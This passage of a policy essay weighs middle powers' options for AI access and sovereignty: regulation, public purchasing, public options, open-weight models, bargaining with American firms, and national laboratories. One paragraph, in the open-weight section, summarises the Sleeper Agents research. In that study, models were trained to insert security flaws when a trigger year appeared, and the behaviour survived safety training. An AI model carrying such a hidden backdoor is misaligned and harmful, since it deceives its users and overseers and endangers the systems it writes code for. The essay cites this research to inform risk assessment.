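The argument from experience is good, but it mostly supports something smaller than a frontier laboratory. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired researchers from leading companies and tested models before their release without training a frontier model itself. It has relied on companies to grant access voluntarily, though a legislature could make that compulsory. But testers don't learn how much each precaution costs, so they can't easily judge a company's claim that another month of safety tests would ruin it.

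The argument about participation is weaker, because a law on what every model must refuse gives citizens some control over all models, while a public hearing on what a public model should refuse covers only that model. Parliament votes on the law even if experts draft it.

Competition law can make it easier for customers to leave a company. Regulators could require chatbots to let users take their history elsewhere, as Stanger proposes, or stop cloud companies from favouring their own models. But cases against large companies are slow. The European Commission opened one against Google for favouring its own shopping service in 2010, fined it €2.4 billion in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. AI models would be replaced several times in that period. The EU's Digital Markets Act now sets some duties in advance to avoid such delays. Even so, Green European Journal's *Freeing Europe from Cloud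 Giants* (2026), an interview with the economist Cecilia Rikap, opens with the judgement that Europe's attempts to rein in Big Tech through regulation have fallen short.

Regulation does little for resilience, because a government can set conditions for selling a model but can't easily make a foreign company sell it. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, and no European law could have overruled the US Commerce Department in June 2026. Whether regulation improves equity depends largely on the size of the market. The EU could require companies to test their models in Maltese as a condition of selling to 450 million people, but companies might leave Malawi if it required the same for Chichewa.

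### Public purchasing and a public option

Governments can also bargain as customers. Public bodies in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, according to Huxiu's *拼不过中美，又不甘依附* (2026). Half a percent of that spent on AI would be €10 billion a year, about as much as the CERN for AI proposal would cost. A buyer of that size could demand a year's notice before a company retires a model, a limit on price rises, and software that also works with a rival's model. These terms would protect hospitals and ministries but would do much less about what companies release to everyone else.

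A government that buys AI also has to be able to judge what it is buying. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that the American government's habit of contracting out technical work has led to high consultants' fees, uneven quality and failures such as the launch of the Affordable Care Act's website. They want the government to hire people who can build AI systems, partly because those people could judge what companies offer. A ministry could hire them without opening its own laboratory.

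A public option goes further than purchasing, because the government itself provides the service to the public. In *The Public Option* (2019), Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott define it as a service that the government offers to everyone at a controlled price and that people can also get privately. Americans, for example, can send parcels through the post office or a private courier, and can borrow books from a public library or buy them in a shop.

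A public option can hold down private prices and influence private terms, because customers can switch to it. A company can charge a customer at most the public price plus whatever extra its own service is worth to that customer. If a public chatbot costs €8 a month and a user would pay €5 more for a better private one, the company can charge at most €13. If the company also insisted on keeping the user's conversations, which the user would pay €4 to avoid, it could charge at most €9.

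However, *v* varies between customers, and this can reverse the result. *The Economics of the Public Option* (Atal, Cuesta and colleagues, 2024) studied the public pharmacies that many local governments in Chile opened from 2015. These pharmacies sold the same drugs as private ones for about a third of the price, but their service was worse. The customers who cared most about price switched, and private pharmacies raised their prices because their remaining customers cared less about it. This made the people who switched better off and those who stayed worse off. A cheap public chatbot might similarly attract students and small charities, while OpenAI charged more to the law firms that stayed. That could still be good for equity, since the people who switched would probably be poorer.

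A government could offer a public option without training a model, either by running an open-weight one or by buying private AI in bulk and selling it on public terms. Buying in bulk would be easier to arrange, but a foreign government could cut off the supply.

### Open-weight models

A government that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep using it without anyone's permission, so for the price of the machines it gets much of what a public backup would provide. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the frontier, but Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) argues that they can change the global balance without beating OpenAI's or Anthropic's models if they are useful, available and widely adopted.

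The competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) writes in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* that Europeans and Americans have both started to adopt open models widely. The Chinese ones are cheap and capable, but using them raises security questions.

A model running on Finnish servers doesn't send records to Beijing merely because a Chinese company trained it. Hidden behaviour is a harder problem. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Unlike these researchers, a ministry that downloads a model doesn't know whether anything has been planted in it, so it might reasonably use the model to summarise letters but not to write software for the electricity grid.

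Nobody has promised to keep paying for new open models. Companies release them to attract developers, sell cloud services or undercut rivals, and any of these reasons could disappear. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, asks in *Import Imperatives* what would keep Chinese companies releasing their best models once other countries depended on them. Beijing could also forbid the releases. Existing copies would still work, but they would fall further behind the frontier. If releases stopped when the best open model was six months behind, its users would be 18 months behind a year later. The gap would matter most in cyber-defence.

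Leicht doubts that middle powers should fund a replacement. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI, he considered a "fast follower", a developer that stays about four months behind the leaders and publishes its models. If it did all the research itself, it would spend almost as much as the leaders and have nothing better to sell. If it copied them, it would need access to their models, which they might withdraw. The US government would also object, because terrorists would get every dangerous capability four months after American companies developed it, and those companies would have only four months to earn money from each model. These objections are strong against a developer four months behind, but much weaker against one that stays 18 months behind, because the cost of matching an older model falls quickly.

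Governments could also pay companies to open up models they have already trained. In *Patent Buyouts* (1998), the economist Michael Kremer proposed that governments buy valuable patents and let everyone use them, as France did in 1839 with the daguerreotype, an early form of photography. A group of states could pay Mistral or Cohere to publish last year's best model. The price would have to cover what the company still expected to earn from it, which may not be much after a year. People in countries that paid nothing would benefit as well. The buyers would need to test the model before it was published, because they couldn't withdraw it afterward.

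### Trading for access to American models

Leicht thinks middle powers should mostly import AI. He argues that workers, governments and armies with worse models will lose to competitors with better ones, and that no middle power has the money, energy, chips and researchers to build the best models itself. A national champion that falls short can do harm if a government keeps waiting for it to catch up or makes officials use its inferior product to support it.

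Leicht wants governments to negotiate long-term agreements with developers. He suggests contracts that make it easy to switch models, as protection against price rises, and buying from data centres in several countries, in case a supplier starts to ration its service. To prepare for a complete cut-off, he suggests secure national systems for the most sensitive work and a weaker model that allies could share, perhaps by keeping Mistral in business to provide it. He thinks nobody can remove this risk entirely at a bearable cost.

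Countries need something to offer in return for access, and in the 80,000 Hours interview Leicht proposed computing power. American companies are short of data centres to serve their customers. A country could offer a site with a gigawatt of power within one to two years and ask for "access parity", meaning that any model on sale in the United States would also be on sale in that country. The company would then have its own reasons to lobby Washington on the country's behalf.

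Construction costs support part of this plan. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of its electricity price would. So countries with expensive electricity can still make an attractive offer if they grant permits quickly.

Leicht prefers agreements with companies to agreements with the US government, which can reopen a deal over something unrelated. After Britain signed a technology agreement with the United States, Washington brought food safety standards into the talks. But companies can back out too, as OpenAI did when it abandoned its part of the British plan, citing copyright and energy prices.

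His essay "Alliance Engine" extends the bargain to manufacturing. Caffarra (2026) quotes and attacks it in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*. By her account, American companies would supply the models, and European manufacturers would supply factories, data and knowledge of their industries. Governments would encourage joint ventures and relax their rules on industrial data. Europe would get a share of the growth and some leverage over the American AI industry, because each side would need the other.

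Two related works explain why Leicht expects Washington to cooperate. Leicht's *Forging a Pax Silica* argues that shared values have failed to keep alliances steady, and that mutual dependence would be more reliable as long as allies make things America wants. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), which he co-wrote, urges the United States to become the world's default supplier of AI before China can offer a credible alternative. A supplier in a hurry to win customers has reason to offer them good terms, but less reason to keep doing so after it has won them.

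### Caffarra's reply

Caffarra thinks the bargain would turn Europe's dependence on American cloud companies into a deeper dependence inside its factories. To be useful, a model would need access to a manufacturer's designs, trade secrets, contracts and profit margins, and she asks why anyone should trust that this information would stay in Europe. She argues that profits go to whoever has more bargaining power, that bargaining power depends on having alternatives, and that long-term contracts are almost never enforceable. Once a factory depends on one model, it has no alternative. She thinks Europe made this mistake before, when companies built their businesses on American app stores and search engines and expected fair treatment. There were two app stores and two million apps, so the stores could easily do without any one app.

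A simple bargaining model, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, shows what Leicht and Caffarra disagree about. Suppose Europe and an American company can produce a value *V* together. Europe would have *a* without a deal, and the company would have *b*. If they split the gain from the deal equally, Europe gets:

*a* + ½(*V* − *a* − *b*)

In the table, *V* is 100, and all the numbers are invented.

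| Situation | Europe's alternative (*a*) | The company's alternative (*b*) | Europe gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories can still switch models | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Factories can no longer switch | 10 | 20 | 45 |
| The company has also built data centres it can't move | 10 | 0 | 55 |
| Europe also has a model of its own to fall back on | 30 | 0 | 65 |

Caffarra expects Europe to end up in the second row, while Leicht hopes for the third. The outcome depends on which side commits more. If thousands of manufacturers each signed their own contract, they would be in the same position as the apps. Governments would do better by negotiating one agreement for all the manufacturers, which they could do without building any AI.

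The June 2026 order is the nearest thing to a test of whether companies could keep a promise of equal access. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht while Fable 5 was still suspended, objected that companies would be powerless to keep their promises if Washington intervened. Leicht called the episode a red herring because Americans had lost Fable 5 too, so access was still equal. But the order covered only foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut off Americans because it couldn't tell them apart. With a reliable way to check nationality, it could have kept serving Americans, which would have broken the promise on the first day.

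Leicht accepts that a data centre alone wouldn't get allies access to restricted models such as Mythos, and that they would also have to meet American security standards. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that more foreign organisations were due to get Mythos after June, but that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access.

A company could also keep its promise of access but supply a less capable system. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* foresees different countries getting different versions of the same American system, with the supplier controlling each version's tools, updates and performance. An agreement would therefore need to define equal access by what the model can do, and let the buyer test the model.

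Caffarra is more convincing about the danger than about the remedy. She wants Europe to build its own computing infrastructure and points to open-weight models as an alternative to American ones, but the best open-weight models come from China. Her warning applies best to a manufacturer that reorganises itself around one model, and hardly at all to a hospital that pays monthly and can switch. She complains that the other side doesn't disclose enough about its funding, but she has commitments of her own as chair of EuroStack, a campaign for European digital infrastructure.

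Leicht himself doesn't think imports are certain to protect a country. In *The Moonshot*, he writes that for a country that wants real independence, anything short of competing at the frontier is "sovereignty theatre". He told 80,000 Hours that competing there would take about $500 billion over four years and some three million advanced chips, and that every six months of delay might add $100 billion. He would support the attempt if Washington blocked the access deals and governments had the will to pay. His figure is much higher than those in the European proposals because it is for a company that matches the leaders.

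*The Future's Not Set* replies that middle powers should first try the less drastic step of pooling their control over parts of the chip industry and using it to demand access. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory. The United States would find these harder to replace than a data centre in Norway. Threatening to withhold them would be risky, because a country that withheld machines would slow the production of chips it also needs, and the United States could respond with tariffs or by withholding intelligence.

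Bargaining may improve access, but it gives the public no say in which models American companies build. It also favours countries with something to offer, such as a chip industry or a gigawatt of spare power, over countries like Malawi that have neither.

### The Brookings position

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), an essay by Douglas Rediker, takes a position between Leicht's and Caffarra's, arguing that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep a real choice. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, summarises the proposal as "modular sovereignty". A country would keep an alternative in the layers of AI that matter most to it, such as computing power, data or models, and accept dependence in the others. By this standard, a state that buys nine-tenths of its AI abroad may be safer than one that buys a tenth, if that tenth runs the electricity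 grid and nobody can replace it.

Rediker would concentrate on hospitals, ports, energy and defence, where reliability, local data and legal control can matter more than the best model. Governments would create demand by promising to buy, as they did for Airbus, and would make security, control and fair access conditions of purchase. This should be cheaper than a frontier laboratory and would use money that governments already spend.

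Rediker also draws a lesson from Gaia-X, a project that France and Germany started in 2019 to strengthen European cloud computing. It became mainly an association for setting standards, which Rediker argues can't replace an organisation responsible for delivering a product. This position is less of an alternative to public AI than it first appears, because somebody has to run the replacement when an American supplier fails. A private company could do it under contract, but if no company will promise to keep spare capacity ready for years, a public body may have to.

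### National public laboratories

A national laboratory avoids most of the difficulties of being governed by several countries. One parliament can set its mission, no foreign minister can block a purchase, and voters know who is responsible. This gives it a stronger claim to legitimacy at home than a joint laboratory would have, though not abroad. It could also start sooner and give priority to national languages, as Switzerland's Apertus and several Nordic models have done.

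This independence costs more per person in small countries. A €2 billion model would cost about €24 per resident in Germany and €357 in Finland. Finland would probably spend less and get a weaker model. Larger states are combining public and private development in different ways. Fortune (2026) describes a large state-led effort in South Korea and heavy investment by the Emirati company G42.

States could recover some of the lost scale without a common council. If Germany published its national model, Finland could adapt it and might spend its own money on speech data or medical tests that Germany could use in return. States could promise each other working copies in a written agreement. But this works only while Germany wants to pay, and Finland would have no vote on what Germany trained next. National laboratories also leave each country exposed if its own government fails, unless another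 state keeps a copy that the new rulers can't delete.

### Combining the alternatives

Most governments will use several of these measures, and some work better together. A public service that ran open-weight models on public computers would protect hospitals against an American order cutting off their access to AI, at a fraction of the cost of training a model. Purchasing rules that require software to work with more than one model would let hospitals switch to the public service quickly. Regulators could deal with dangerous releases, which neither measure addresses.

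Owning some AI capacity could also help a state to bargain. In the invented example above, a European model raises Europe's alternative, *a*, by 20 but its share of the deal by only 10, because raising *a* also shrinks the gain from the deal, which offsets half the improvement. Better terms would justify spending up to 10 on the model, even if nobody used it. If free Chinese models had already raised *a* to 25, a European one would increase Europe's share by only 2.5. The threat to use the European model must also be credible. Leicht points out that a new laboratory would need American chips, and probably American coding agents (AI systems that write software) initially, so Washington could retaliate by withholding them.

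Vincent and colleagues are probably right that building AI makes a state better at regulating it, but it may also make the state less willing to do so. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general AI models in the AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead, when France had Mistral to protect and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Governments would have an even stronger motive to protect a laboratory they owned. Norway faced a similar conflict over oil, and in 1972 it created a state oil company and a separate directorate to oversee the industry. A state with its own AI laboratory could also set up a separate regulator, letting engineers move there from the laboratory but keeping the laboratory's managers out of the regulator's decisions.

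The table describes what each alternative would do if a government relied on it alone.

| Alternative | Legitimacy | Resilience | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation and competition law | Strong for citizens of the state that makes the rules, weak for people elsewhere | Makes switching easier but supplies no replacement | Good where companies want the market, poor elsewhere |
| Public purchasing and a public option | Gives buyers some control over terms but not over what companies release | Good against business failures, and against foreign orders if the state runs its own copy | Good for the people it serves, though others may pay more |
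| Open-weight models | Users can refuse a model but have no say in the next one | Good while the models are recent and there are enough machines to run them | Good for people who have the skills and money to run them |
| Bargaining for access | Adds almost no public control | Good against price rises, poor against an American order | Good for countries with something to trade |
| National public laboratories | Strong at home, weak abroad | Good against foreign cut-offs, poor if the home government fails | Good for national languages, poor for countries that can't afford one |
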